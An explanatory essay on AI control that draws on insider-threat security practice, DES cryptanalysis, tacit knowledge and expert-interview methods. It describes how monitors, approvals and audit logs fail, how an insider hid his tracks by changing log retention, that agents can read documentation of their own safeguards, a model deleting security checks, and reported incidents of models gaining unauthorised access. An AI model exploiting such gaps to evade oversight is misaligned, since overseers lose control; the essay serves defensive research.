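# Bringing Unpublished Security Practice into AI Control Research

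## AI control and the security knowledge it draws on

AI control is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. It deals mostly with AI agents, which are models that act by themselves on a computer, for instance by writing and running code, instead of only answering questions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) distinguishes AI control, which tries to stop agents from succeeding at any harm they attempt, from AI alignment, which tries to produce agents that never attempt it.

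Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI. To do their jobs, staff at a bank or an intelligence agency need access to things they could steal or break, and some of those staff turn out to be untrustworthy. AI control researchers expect agents to end up in the same position. An agent that repairs a company's software has to read, run and change that software, and it will likely need more of an engineer's access as it takes over more of an engineer's job.

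Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, the Berkeley nonprofit whose researchers coined the term "AI control" in 2023. In his 2025 talk *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care*, he predicted that people would eventually have to treat AI as a source of insider threat, the security profession's term for danger from trusted staff. Others have since taken up the idea. In a memo from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) urge government agencies and contractors to treat the models they deploy as insider risks. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a plan to treat its internal agents as potentially misaligned and widen their permissions step by step as it verifies their behaviour.

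### An engineer with production access

Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary company security, and one example can explain it. An engineer at a company that runs an online service looks after its production systems, the live machines and databases that customers use. When a database fails at night, she has to log in, find out what is wrong, restart programs and sometimes delete damaged records. The same access would also let her copy every customer's private messages.

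*Insider threat* is the risk that someone with legitimate access will misuse it. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it to include harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, counts complacent and accidental acts as well as malicious ones, so a mistyped delete command qualifies. Official definitions are less consistent about who counts as an insider. One definition in NIST's glossary entry *insider* is an "entity" inside the security perimeter that uses its access in a way the people who granted it did not approve. Under that definition, the engineer becomes an insider only when she copies the messages, and software could be an insider too. Another definition in the same entry covers any person with authorised access, so she is an insider from her first day and software cannot be one.

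Nickolas Sharp had roughly this engineer's job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023), Sharp was a senior developer at a New York technology company, with access to the credentials for its cloud servers. In December 2020 he downloaded gigabytes of confidential data. He changed the company's log retention rules, and renamed session files so that the activity would look like his colleagues' work. Then, while working on the team that was repairing the damage, he sent the company an anonymous ransom note asking for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million.

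*Least privilege* is the principle of giving each person or program only the access its task needs. An engineer who usually only needs to restart one program, for example, should not have standing access to the whole database. *Design for Least Privilege*, a book chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, advises companies to replace the open command line, where an engineer can type anything, with small tools that each do one thing. *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) describes how this works at scale. Engineers are eligible for powerful roles but must request temporary membership, typically for less than a day. Their commands go through a "safe proxy", a program that carries out only commands from a defined set. It can run a harmless command immediately, such as listing how much memory a service uses, but a command to delete data has to wait until a second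 person agrees.

Requiring a second person is a form of *separation of duties*, which means dividing a sensitive task so that nobody can complete it alone. NIST's glossary entry *SoD* gives the example of a payroll office where the person who authorises a paycheck may not also prepare it. An organisation can enforce the rule statically, by declaring that no one may ever hold two particular roles, or dynamically, by checking each action when someone attempts it. A static rule might bar anyone who administers the production databases from also administering the logs, which would have made Sharp's cover-up harder. Under a dynamic rule, the engineer could write and review code, but the system would not let her approve her own change.

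Google requires a business reason and approval by several people, which it calls multi-party authorisation, for access to production services. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason has to refer to an emergency in progress. Barrett and his co-authors warn that multi-party authorisation has little value unless people really can say no. An engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing over her desk. An approver who sees a request for general access also knows much less about what will follow than one who sees a single command. They suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team afterwards.

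An *audit log* records who did what, and when. An entry showing that the engineer opened a session on a production machine reveals almost nothing about what she did there, and Barrett and colleagues note that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that record such sessions. Entries that include the exact command or a ticket number are far more useful. With a ticket number, a program can check that a support worker who opened a customer's payment details was handling that customer's case.

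Someone also has to read the log. At Google, an engineer's teammates usually review her emergency access, since they can tell when she keeps opening a resource she has no reason to touch. A central team searches for outside attackers, because such an attacker may leave only one or two odd traces in each department.

Large organisations also have an *insider-threat programme*, a team with its own procedures that assumes all of this has already failed and looks for misuse by people who already have access. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), a conversation with Shlegeris at a conference on AI control, retired FBI special agent Steve Kelly said that US agencies once ran such efforts unevenly. The government set common standards after Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks, and agencies were still putting the reforms in place when Edward Snowden made his disclosures. Kelly thinks the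 programme should be somewhat independent of the security department, for the same reason that a company keeps its audit committee separate.

Much of the detail here concerns how safeguards work in daily use, such as when an approver grants a request with little scrutiny and which exceptions a company keeps. Google, for example, keeps one route by which a lone engineer can get in without approval, in case a fault locks everyone out, and stores the keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware. This is *operational knowledge*, and the people who hold it are *practitioners*, whose job is or was to protect an organisation. Outsiders can easily miss it. Kelly remarked that most minor violations come from staff trying to get their work done. Shlegeris objected that this must make the malicious ones harder to spot. Kelly drew laughter by replying that people are not supposed to push against the controls.

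### Security from outsiders and from insiders

By then, Shlegeris had begun to think about how this body of practice relates to AI control, and in June 2025 he published an argument about it, *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. In it, he distinguishes two ends of a spectrum of security work.

Security from outsiders is at one end, and it is how Facebook deals with its users. Nothing a user types into the box for a new post must be able to expose a stranger's private messages. Facebook has too many users for staff to watch each one, so it relies on fixed limits enforced by software. These limits are practical because users need only a few narrow kinds of access.

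At the other end is security against insiders, such as Facebook's own engineers. They need wide and finely graded access, and no fixed list of permitted actions would cover their work, so the company relies on human checks. A colleague reviews code before it reaches sensitive data, and several engineers must approve a dangerous command. This is workable because engineers are few compared with users and cannot keep testing the defences, since an employer who catches one trying can dismiss them or call the police.

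Real organisations mix the two. Security staff investigate odd events that may point to an outside hacker, and companies build safe administrative tools so that engineers need less raw access. The engineer with her safe proxy falls between the two.

Shlegeris claims that AI agents combine the difficulties of guarding against engineers and users. They will need broad access to do their jobs, as engineers do, and will outnumber the people who guard against them, as users do. Fixed limits would then be too restrictive for useful work, and there would be too few reviewers to compensate for loosening them. He adds that security staff at AI companies often fail to anticipate this. When they discuss agents that will work as engineers, they seem to imagine the agents interacting with small, locked-down systems, as outsiders would.

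The point about numbers is hard to dispute for a company that runs thousands of agents. The point about access is much less certain. Shlegeris guesses that agents will need an insider's access, but says he is not sure. His argument depends heavily on this guess, because if agents can do most of their work through narrow tools, the security staff he criticises have understood the problem well enough.

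### The practitioners' replies

Shlegeris had complained that security people do not seem to find the distinction as important as he does. Several commenters disputed the post, saying they spoke from experience. One, who reported a background in enterprise IT and systems administration, agreed that the distinction matters but had seen security people take it seriously in other settings. Another called the distinction deeply ingrained in the profession, and added that it blurs in practice because the most damaging outsider is one who steals an insider's credentials.

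The systems administrator also offered a reason why security staff might sensibly plan to treat agents as outsiders. The staff probably have in mind a hard boundary between the machines that run the model and the tools it may use, which need not share any hardware. Any trace of the agent's activity on the wrong side of that boundary would then be suspicious and deserve investigation, just as a user's would. Companies already divide human access in a similar way. In a large enough firm, the administrators who can reach most systems may have no access to the systems that log their actions, which a separate team runs. This explanation is specific and plausible, and Shlegeris's post does not discuss it.

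The same commenter then explained why a researcher might not have come across such arrangements. Information security "mostly happens outside of academic literature", the commenter wrote, and companies do not like to discuss their precautions. The commenter added that anyone who wants a rounded picture will probably need to talk to many people with industry experience, because nobody sees very many systems in full detail in one career. This limit applies to every practitioner, including the commenter.

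A user named hmartyb replied more bluntly that the framing "reflects a lack of exposure" to practice. The user sees AI as a tool with no intentions of its own, the next step in automation after scripts and macros. IT departments, in this view, have always had to trust human administrators, and the worst threats to their systems are social. The user argues that a properly aligned AI is easier to manage than a person because a company can explicitly enforce the alignment of its software but not of its staff.

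The reply conflates two kinds of claim. Shlegeris told Kelly that he was not a professional in the field, and a practitioner may well know better than he does how IT departments have handled internal risk. But whether a company can enforce the alignment of an AI model is a question about AI, which experience administering networks does not answer. AI control exists because its researchers think companies may be unable to do this. As an example, another participant said that a language model told not to delete the existing security checks will eventually delete them.

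Other replies addressed the argument's weak point, its claim about access. One reader thought companies would give agents an employee's privileges because every restriction makes a human a bottleneck, and because a single agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to build. A second replied that developers would also ship features faster with unrestricted access to the production servers, yet most software companies do not grant it. A third argued that agents need less access than people do, since an agent can ask permission for particular database rows each time it needs them, while a person who had to do that a thousand times in a row would quit.

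These replies depend on how workplaces operate in practice. The second reader's answer is good if companies keep restricting production access when a deadline is close, but much weaker if the rule exists mainly in the written policy. The participants in the thread give only their own impressions of which is true.

A researcher who wants to build on established security practice therefore has to obtain knowledge that practitioners have mostly not written down, and then work out whether it is sound. The exchange with hmartyb suggests that asking an expert is not enough to establish that, and Martin and Mercer (2025) acknowledge in *I'm Sorry Dave* that much of personnel security has only limited empirical support.

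Both questions became pressing in 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during testing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company attributed the first three partly to "a failure of operational security", and said separately that its internal use of agents had grown to a scale that traditional methods of access and monitoring were not designed for.

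## Four reasons why security knowledge goes unpublished

The systems administrator who replied to Shlegeris said that companies do not like to discuss their precautions. That is one reason researchers rarely see how companies protect themselves, and there are at least three others. A researcher has to tell them apart, because a method for uncovering one kind of unpublished knowledge can be useless for another.

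Suppose that the engineer with production access copies her customers' messages, and her employer's insider-threat team investigates. The team works partly from a classified list of warning signs that an intelligence agency shared with it. The number of records she can open before an alarm goes off is a company secret. The team always calls an employee's manager before opening a case, because a manager once cleared up a false alarm in five minutes, but nobody has written this down. One investigator can tell that the engineer's explanation is rehearsed but cannot say how.

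*Classified* knowledge is information that a state has marked as secret and that its holders may not legally share without authorisation. *Confidential* knowledge is information that a company chooses to withhold, usually through contracts that forbid its staff to reveal it. *Unwritten* knowledge is what its holder is able and free to explain but has never had a reason to write down. *Tacit* knowledge is what its holder uses in skilled work but cannot fully put into words.

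| Kind | What can make it available | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Declassification; independent rediscovery; a clearance, though the cleared reader may not publish | An interview, since the holder would break the law by answering |
| Confidential | The company's own decision; a regulator or court that can demand it; an auditor who promises secrecy | A security clearance; the goodwill of employees whose contracts forbid them to talk |
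| Unwritten | A question from someone who knows enough to ask it | A demand for documents, since none exist |
| Tacit | Long practice beside someone who has the skill; hiring that person | A clearance, a release of documents or a single interview |

A piece of knowledge can belong to more than one row. An investigator at an intelligence agency may have a tacit skill that she uses only on classified cases, so a researcher would have to get past both obstacles.

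### A state secret that outsiders could check

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages that pass between cash machines and a central computer. The cipher IBM designed became a US national standard in 1977, called the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The government published the whole algorithm but not the reasoning behind it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and deciphers foreign communications for the US government, had advised IBM, and many people suspected that the government was hiding a deliberate weakness.

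DES encrypts a message 64 bits at a time, in sixteen rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the secret key, then feeds the result through eight lookup tables called S-boxes, each of which replaces six bits with four. Without the S-boxes the cipher would be linear, and an attacker could break it with simple algebra. The strength of DES depends heavily on the numbers the designers chose for these tables.

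Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, described a new attack on ciphers of this type. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. DES mixes in the key with XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. When two inputs *a* and *b* meet the same piece of key *k*, the key cancels out:

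(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

So the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. The tables also produce some output differences more often than others, which helps the attacker. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs and 16 possible output differences, so a perfectly even table would produce each output difference twice. For one input difference to the first DES table, eight of the 16 output differences never occur and one occurs eight times. An attacker can chain likely differences from round to round, look for a pair of encrypted messages that fits the whole chain, and work back from it to bits of the key.

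The attack did rather badly against DES itself. Biham and Shamir broke an eight-round version in under two minutes on a personal computer, but the full sixteen rounds took 2^58 steps, more than the 2^56 needed to try every key. When they rearranged the cipher's eight tables into a particular order, the attack on all sixteen rounds needed only about 2^46 steps, some four thousand times fewer. DES became very easy to break with random tables, and changing a single entry in one table could be enough to weaken it. In their abstract, they mention the "crucial role of the (unpublished) design rules".

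Outsiders could verify the secret from the design alone. Someone who had never heard of the attack would most likely have chosen tables about as weak against it as random ones. The real tables were far stronger, so whoever chose them very probably knew about the attack. Because the tables had been public since the mid-1970s, that knowledge had to be at least that old.

Biham and Shamir (1993) report in the preface to *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, had just confirmed to them that the team knew of the attack in 1974. Coppersmith (1994) gave his own account the following year in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. The team had called it the "T attack". After discussions with the NSA, the team kept its design rules secret because they would have revealed a technique that worked against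 many ciphers and on which the United States was ahead of other countries.

Coppersmith also listed the rules. One allows at most eight of the 32 pairs to share an output difference, so each table that the difference reaches passes it on as the attacker hopes with a probability of at most one quarter. Others force the difference to reach at least 1.6 tables per round on average, except for one pattern that needed its own rule. Over twelve rounds that makes about nineteen tables, and multiplying their probabilities together gives less than one in 200 billion. Anyone with a computer can check that the published tables obey the rules. A group outside IBM had worked out several of the rules from the tables by 1976, fourteen years before the attack that explained them appeared in the open literature.

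Coppersmith admits to strong opinions about DES, but readers do not need to trust him on any of this. The tables cannot show, however, whether IBM or the NSA thought of the attack first, or what else either of them knew, so readers have to trust him on those points. When Biham and Shamir asked whether this was the strongest attack on DES that his team had been aware of, he refused to answer, even though he was friendly, well informed and otherwise willing to discuss the subject.

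The case also shows how company and state secrecy can overlap. The encyclopedia entry *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Walter Tuchman, another designer, recalling that the team numbered its documents and locked them in safes because they counted as US government secrets. IBM staff had written the documents at IBM for a commercial product, yet the company was apparently not free to publish them.

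However, work in cryptography is unusually easy for outsiders to check. The algorithm was public, and anyone can calculate how well it resists an attack. A researcher who hears that an intelligence agency has a better way of spotting disloyal staff usually has nothing public to examine and no equivalent of the random tables to compare the method with.

### An AI company seen from outside

AI control researchers encounter company secrecy more directly than other kinds, because the agents they worry about run inside a handful of companies. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies what could go wrong when an AI company lets a coding agent work on the company's own software. Safety engineers in aviation or nuclear power would start from a description of how the system operates. No AI company publishes one, so the researchers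 described a generic company, using published safety policies, risk reports, documentation released with new models, legislation, blog posts and talks by company staff.

They inferred a company that limits how fast data can leave its network, which slows the theft of model weights (the files that make up the trained model). It requires several people to approve access to the most sensitive assets. Automated monitors check the agents' actions and pass a small share of cases to human reviewers. Agents need approval to run commands that are not on an approved list, and a person normally reviews their code before it enters the shared codebase. Some of the published detail is surprisingly exact. OpenAI had reported that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with a 30-minute delay, and Anthropic had reported that its reviewers get through roughly thirty summaries a week.

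The researchers had expected a lack of public information to be a serious obstacle, but report that it was less of a problem than they feared. This is some evidence against the claim that AI companies' safeguards are simply hidden. However, their list mixes safeguards that companies have described with "reasonable modelling assumptions", and they do not suggest that any one company has all of them.

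The public documents say much more about mechanisms than about who is responsible for them. The researchers found lists of permitted commands, but nothing about who keeps the lists up to date. They found a named role that can authorise a wider deployment of a model, but no named role that can narrow it. This doesn't prove that the companies lack such people, since a company may have an owner for its command list and have seen no reason to mention it.

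Silence in a public document is therefore ambiguous. Carlucci and colleagues treated an unmentioned practice as present if it is so universal in the industry that nobody would reasonably take silence to mean absence. This rule is sensible and probably unavoidable, but it depends on the analysts already knowing what everyone in the industry does. An analyst who has never worked on a security team could easily assume a practice is universal when it isn't, or fail to recognize one that is.

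Carlucci and colleagues also distinguish "work-as-imagined", the way documents describe a job, from "work-as-done". One method they used, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, is meant to find ways that ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident even when nothing has broken. Its users are supposed to observe the work directly, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents. They describe a scenario in which a company loosens several safeguards at once, each for a good reason. Exceptions to the permission rules pile up, someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the number of code changes grows while the number of reviewers does not. The researchers say that only the developers have the data that could confirm this scenario, though most people who have worked in a large organisation will find it easy to believe.

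More openness would not fill every gap, because some of the missing information does not exist. Carlucci and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement, in one of its risk reports, that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. An outsider might otherwise assume that the company had this information and was withholding it.

For the rest, they propose disclosure in two tiers. Companies would publish rough or aggregated figures and give full operational data, in confidence, to an auditor such as a national AI safety institute. There is good reason to keep the details confidential, since a list of every exception to a company's restrictions would help an attacker. It may even help the agents, because OpenAI acknowledges that its internal coding agents can read the documentation of their own safeguards. But an auditor who learns how a safeguard fails in practice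 can correct that company and cannot tell other researchers. Those researchers would have to rely on the aggregated figures or ask the companies, which often refuse to answer.

### Unasked or unsayable

Much of what a security team knows is neither classified nor worth keeping secret. Everyone on the team knows it already and new staff pick it up in a few weeks, so writing it down would be a chore with no obvious reader. One small example is the systems administrator's remark that the people who run a large firm's machines may have no access to the logs of their own actions. This was easy to learn once Shlegeris had raised a related subject in public, but a researcher who did not suspect such arrangements existed would not have known to ask. Occasionally staff also have a reason not to write something down, as when lawyers influence what a company records after a breach.

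Tacit knowledge looks similar from outside, because it is also missing from the documents. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers toward the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Few cyclists could state this rule, and learning it does not teach anyone to balance.

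The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). *Relational* tacit knowledge could be put into words, but stays unspoken because of the relationships between people. For example, someone may be concealing it or may not realise that the listener lacks it. *Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the body and brain, like a cyclist's balance. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person can acquire it only by taking part, like the understanding of other road users that a cyclist needs in heavy traffic.

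Collins's relational category includes state secrets, company secrets and everything that nobody has bothered to write down. Only somatic and collective knowledge are tacit in the strict sense of being impossible to put fully into words. One could therefore object that much so-called tacit knowledge is just knowledge that nobody has asked about. For example, an investigator says that after a few years "you get a feel for it", the interviewer records the skill as tacit, and neither of them finds out that the feel consists largely of four or five things she checks.

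### Building a bomb from written instructions

The most thorough study of the question in a secretive field is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), which asks whether the world could ever lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. If designs and textbooks are enough, it could not, since much of the physics is public and the rest is on file. If the work also depends on skills that pass from person to person, a long enough pause could destroy those skills. The study's definition of tacit knowledge covers whatever "has not been (and perhaps cannot be)" completely formulated, so it leaves open whether that knowledge could be written down. MacKenzie reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

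MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. They neither sought nor received a security clearance, and they asked only about unclassified matters. They learned nothing about the design of any particular weapon, but they learned a good deal about how designers work, train newcomers and decide what to trust. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to study security teams, because classification protects particular facts but often leaves much of the surrounding practice open to interviewers.

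One designer in the study said he had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and had been unable to. This may be the study's most valuable detail for telling the four reasons apart. Secrecy was no obstacle, because the book was to be classified, and his younger colleagues would have been glad to have it. That leaves the possibility that the knowledge could not be put into words. But his explanation, "It's too dynamic", could also mean that the field changed faster than he could write, and one remembered attempt is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

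Other designers said that a newcomer with the right physics background needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully competent. By the 1980s they had simulation programs of up to a million lines, into which the laboratories had put as much explicit knowledge as they could, but the programs were still approximations. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured force of an explosion came within 25% of it. They relied on experience to judge which parts of a simulation to believe, so junior designers took their results to senior ones.

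MacKenzie and Spinardi then turned to history. If documents were enough, people who had them should have succeeded quickly. The Livermore laboratory opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, and its cleared staff could read what Los Alamos had written. Its first two tests failed, the first so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing afterwards. But Livermore had deliberately tried a different design from the one in the documents, so the failures are imperfect evidence that skill takes more than access to documents.

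The Soviet team set out to copy the American plutonium bomb, using a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on it at Los Alamos and spied for the Soviet Union. The copy took four years, slightly longer than the original, and according to the project's leader his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. British scientists had helped to build the American bomb and compiled a working manual from memory, but they needed five years and ended up with a different design from the one they meant to copy. However, both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that they cannot separate that time from the time spent on design. They also note that the first test seems to have worked in every country that followed the United States. If tacit skill is what these programmes lacked, people with enough time and money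 can evidently rebuild it without a teacher.

In a later experiment, Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to produce a credible atomic bomb design using only unclassified material. They succeeded, as Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* recounts. So outsiders can work out a state's secret design, as Biham and Shamir did with the attack on DES. But the three never had to build anything, and whenever they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing and an intermediary passed the description to experienced bomb designers. The result therefore has little bearing on whether novices can manage without experienced designers.

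Some of the evidence in MacKenzie and Spinardi's own study supports the objection that tacit knowledge is often just knowledge nobody has asked about. In one step of making a warhead, workers had to strip the oxide from a metal surface, and the way they clamped the part in its holder could change how fast the oxide came off. Nobody would think to put that in a manual, but someone who had noticed it could explain it in a sentence. The objection explains the next part of the job less well. Workers judged that the surface was clean when it turned shiny and then slightly hazy, and the laboratory had tried several instruments without finding one that did this as well as the human eye. A manual could easily tell workers to look for the haze, but recognising the right haze seems to take practice.

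MacKenzie and Spinardi also acknowledge that the physicists at Los Alamos might have lacked explicit knowledge from another discipline, such as metallurgy. They think the historical record suggests otherwise, but call this conclusion tentative. In security, too, what looks to a computer scientist like an investigator's instinct may be part of a fraud examiner's standard training.

Their other doubt is about the designers' motives. Governments were then discussing a ban on nuclear tests, and designers who opposed it had good reason to say that their judgement depended on testing and could not be replaced by a computer. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs. This is a fair answer in that case, but Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear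 Weapons Experts*, argues more generally that the content of tacit knowledge is always open to dispute, and that people tend to take the side that suits their interests. A security consultant who is paid by the day for her judgement also has an obvious interest in saying that it cannot be written down.

On balance, the study makes it likely that some of the designers' skill was tacit in the strict sense, but how much is very uncertain. It is safer for researchers to assume that a practitioner's knowledge is merely unwritten until careful questioning fails to draw it out, because being wrong about this wastes a few hours of interviews, while wrongly assuming the knowledge is tacit means never asking for it.

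When questioning fails, a skill can still be transferred by bringing in someone who has it. The physicists at Los Alamos were making slow progress on implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives, partly because their approach was too mathematical. Geoffrey Taylor, a British expert on the motion of fluids, rescued them. Most of the simple, intuitive ideas that gave them a physical understanding of the problem reportedly came from conversations with him.

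### Whether the gap matters

That some security knowledge is unpublished does not yet show that AI control research suffers from the lack of it. The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Practitioners know things about how safeguards work in daily use that AI control researchers do not.
2. Those things are not in print.
3. They bear on AI agents.
4. Someone can get them from the practitioners to the people who design safeguards for agents.

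If all four hold, researchers who work only from publications are missing useful knowledge that they could obtain. All four are needed. For instance, if the knowledge is already in print, researchers only need to read more, and they can't use knowledge that can't be transferred to them, however relevant it is.

DES shows that the first two premises can be true together for a long time. People at IBM understood an attack in 1974 that university researchers first published in 1990. Cryptographers could measure the DES tables and prove that the IBM team had known something. But practitioners who say they know how to run an approval system may only be used to running it in a certain way. The first premise therefore needs evidence, beyond their word, that the practices they describe exist and achieve their purpose.

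It is also uncertain that the knowledge is unpublished. Carlucci and colleagues found more public material than they expected, and Google has published a fairly detailed account of its approval system. A researcher who hasn't found a practice described in print may not have looked in the right place, and hmartyb accused Shlegeris of roughly this. Breach reports and compliance frameworks are the obvious places to check before concluding that a practice is undocumented.

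The relevance of this knowledge to AI agents has the least support so far. It depends partly on Shlegeris's guess that agents will need an insider's access, and partly on what the knowledge is about. An investigator who can hear that an explanation is rehearsed learned to do so by listening to people, and there is little reason to expect that skill to work on a language model. Knowledge about the staff who operate a safeguard should carry over much better. If approvers stop reading requests when there are too many, they will presumably do so whether engineers or agents send them, and agents are likely to send more.

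Whether this knowledge can reach AI control research depends on which kind it is. Most classified knowledge will stay out of reach unless someone rediscovers it. A company can share confidential knowledge with an auditor, but it will mostly go no further. An AI company can gain tacit skill by hiring someone who has it, which may make that company safer without adding anything to the research that others can use. Unwritten knowledge is the only kind that a researcher can hope to collect and publish with just permission, time and good questions. It is unclear how much of practitioners' knowledge is of this kind, and the only way to find out is to ask them.

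## Interviewing practitioners and watching them work

A researcher who asks security practitioners what they do will usually hear the official procedure. An investigator on an insider-threat team might say that when an alert comes in, she opens a case, collects the logs and sends her findings to the legal department. This is probably true, but the researcher could have read it in the team's handbook. The investigator has left out that she always calls the employee's manager first, which she would happily have explained if asked.

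She may not be hiding anything. A general question about her job invites her to describe a typical case, as the procedure already does, and the phone call may be so routine that she no longer thinks of it as a step. The official answer is also the safest one to give a stranger if her contract forbids her to discuss her employer's precautions.

Skilled people may also have less to report than an interviewer might expect. In *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, a report for the US Army, Klein and MacGregor (1988) argue that experienced people under time pressure rarely compare options. They recognise a situation as a familiar type and take the first course of action that seems workable. If an interviewer later asks how they chose, they have no rejected options to list and may make some up to be helpful.

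Practitioners' first answers can change quickly under questioning, so an interviewer who moves on too soon may record views they don't hold. *Battling the rising insider threat* (Makienko, 2023), a master's thesis at Leiden University, describes interviews with eight security practitioners. All eight at first ranked staff training among the most effective defences against malicious insiders, but as the interviews went on, many conceded that training mainly prevents honest mistakes, such as clicking on a link in a fraudulent email.

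### Going over one real incident

Psychologists call systematically drawing out an expert's knowledge *elicitation*. One of their main techniques is asking about a single event instead of the job in general. The best-known version is the *critical decision method*, which Gary Klein and his colleagues developed by interviewing fire commanders. In *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge*, Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor (1989) present it as a variant of J. C. Flanagan's 1954 critical incident technique. Flanagan's interviewers collected accounts of what people had done in particular situations, and Klein's also ask what the person noticed and how she understood it.

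The interviewer and the expert first choose an incident in which the expert made the decisions herself and her experience mattered. Klein and MacGregor looked for cases that a less experienced person might have been unable to handle, preferably from the previous three months, although they found that people remembered serious incidents well even after a year. They also welcomed accounts of mistakes, which are good evidence of the knowledge a task requires. The expert then tells the whole story while the interviewer mostly keeps quiet. In Klein and MacGregor's experience, this made people more cooperative, because the interviewer came across as a listener rather than an interrogator.

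Next, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline. The interviewer retells the story from notes, and the expert corrects it. *Cognitive Task Analysis* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024), a guide for management researchers, recommends warning the expert that the notes probably contain mistakes, so that she feels free to point them out. In one study it describes, the interviewer asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and name its key scenes. The finished timeline shows what happened in what order, and what the expert knew at each moment. It often exposes gaps and contradictions in the first telling.

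The interviewer then returns to each decision, meaning any moment when the expert, or someone else in her place, could have acted differently. The interviewer asks what she noticed, what she was trying to achieve, what information she wanted but didn't have, and whether the situation reminded her of an earlier case. One fire commander ordered a crowd to move back after remembering a billboard that fell into the street when fire destroyed its supports. The commander might never have mentioned the billboard in response to a general question about crowd control.

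Experts take much of what they know for granted, so the interviewer also asks what a novice would have missed. Klein and MacGregor's team asked about this kind of perceptual skill when they interviewed paramedics, who could recognise heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The interviews produced a list of the signs the paramedics relied on, which became the basis of a training video.

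Finally, the interviewer varies the facts. Wildland firefighters had to say what might have happened if they had not taken a certain action, and their answers showed what they had expected the fire to do. In security work, the interviewer can usefully keep the events the same and change the motive of the person who caused them.

The critical decision method belongs to *cognitive task analysis*, a group of methods for finding out what experts notice, know and decide during difficult work. Most are interviews, though researchers sometimes add observation or documents. Brown and colleagues also describe a quicker method, applied cognitive task analysis, in which the expert divides a task into three to seven steps and answers set questions about the hardest ones, such as whether her judgement has ever conflicted with what her equipment indicated. The quicker method suits a researcher who wants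 an outline of a whole job, such as reviewing requests for access. The critical decision method is better for rare and difficult events, such as an investigation of a colleague.

Interviews and observation both work best when the researcher already knows the field's terms and routines. Otherwise, practitioners will spend much of the session explaining basics, such as what a log retention rule is.

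### An invented interview about audit logs

In the following invented interview, a researcher talks to a member of the logging team at the company whose engineer has production access. Under the company's written policy, only that team may alter audit logs.

The researcher first asks who can alter the logs. The practitioner replies that only the logging team can, and that the people who run the production machines cannot. Her answer repeats the policy, so the researcher learns only that she has read it.

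The interviewer first follows up by asking when she last found entries missing and what happened, in order. She recalls a night in March when the log storage filled up and customers' payments began to fail. The production engineer on call used an emergency account to delete old log files, and accidentally deleted forty minutes of recent ones. So the policy has an exception for the people it normally excludes.

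She found out when she happened to see a dip in a chart the next morning. The company has an automatic alert for missing entries, but her team had turned it off because it sounded every time a server restarted. The policy mentions the alert as a safeguard, but in practice the company was relying on someone looking at a chart.

The researcher then asks what a new colleague would have missed. The practitioner says a newcomer would probably have stopped at the record of the deletion, which showed only the emergency account that a dozen people share. She checked the time of the deletion against the on-call rota and phoned the engineer. The researcher learns from this that the log can't show who altered it, and that the company depends on a rota kept for a different purpose to find out.

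In the last follow-up, the researcher asks her what the engineer would have done if he or she had wanted to hide something. She says that a clever engineer would have left the files alone and shortened the retention period, so that the system automatically deleted the old entries. The production team can approve that change without telling her team. The policy therefore restricts who may edit the logs but not who may set how long the company keeps them. Nickolas Sharp exploited the same kind of gap when he changed his employer's log retention rules.

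Her answers alone don't prove any of this, but each points to something the researcher can ask to see, such as the emergency account's permissions or the alert's settings. Because the answers would also be very useful to a thief, the researcher could publish the general finding, that control over retention can defeat a rule about editing, without the details that would identify the company.

### Published interviews with security staff

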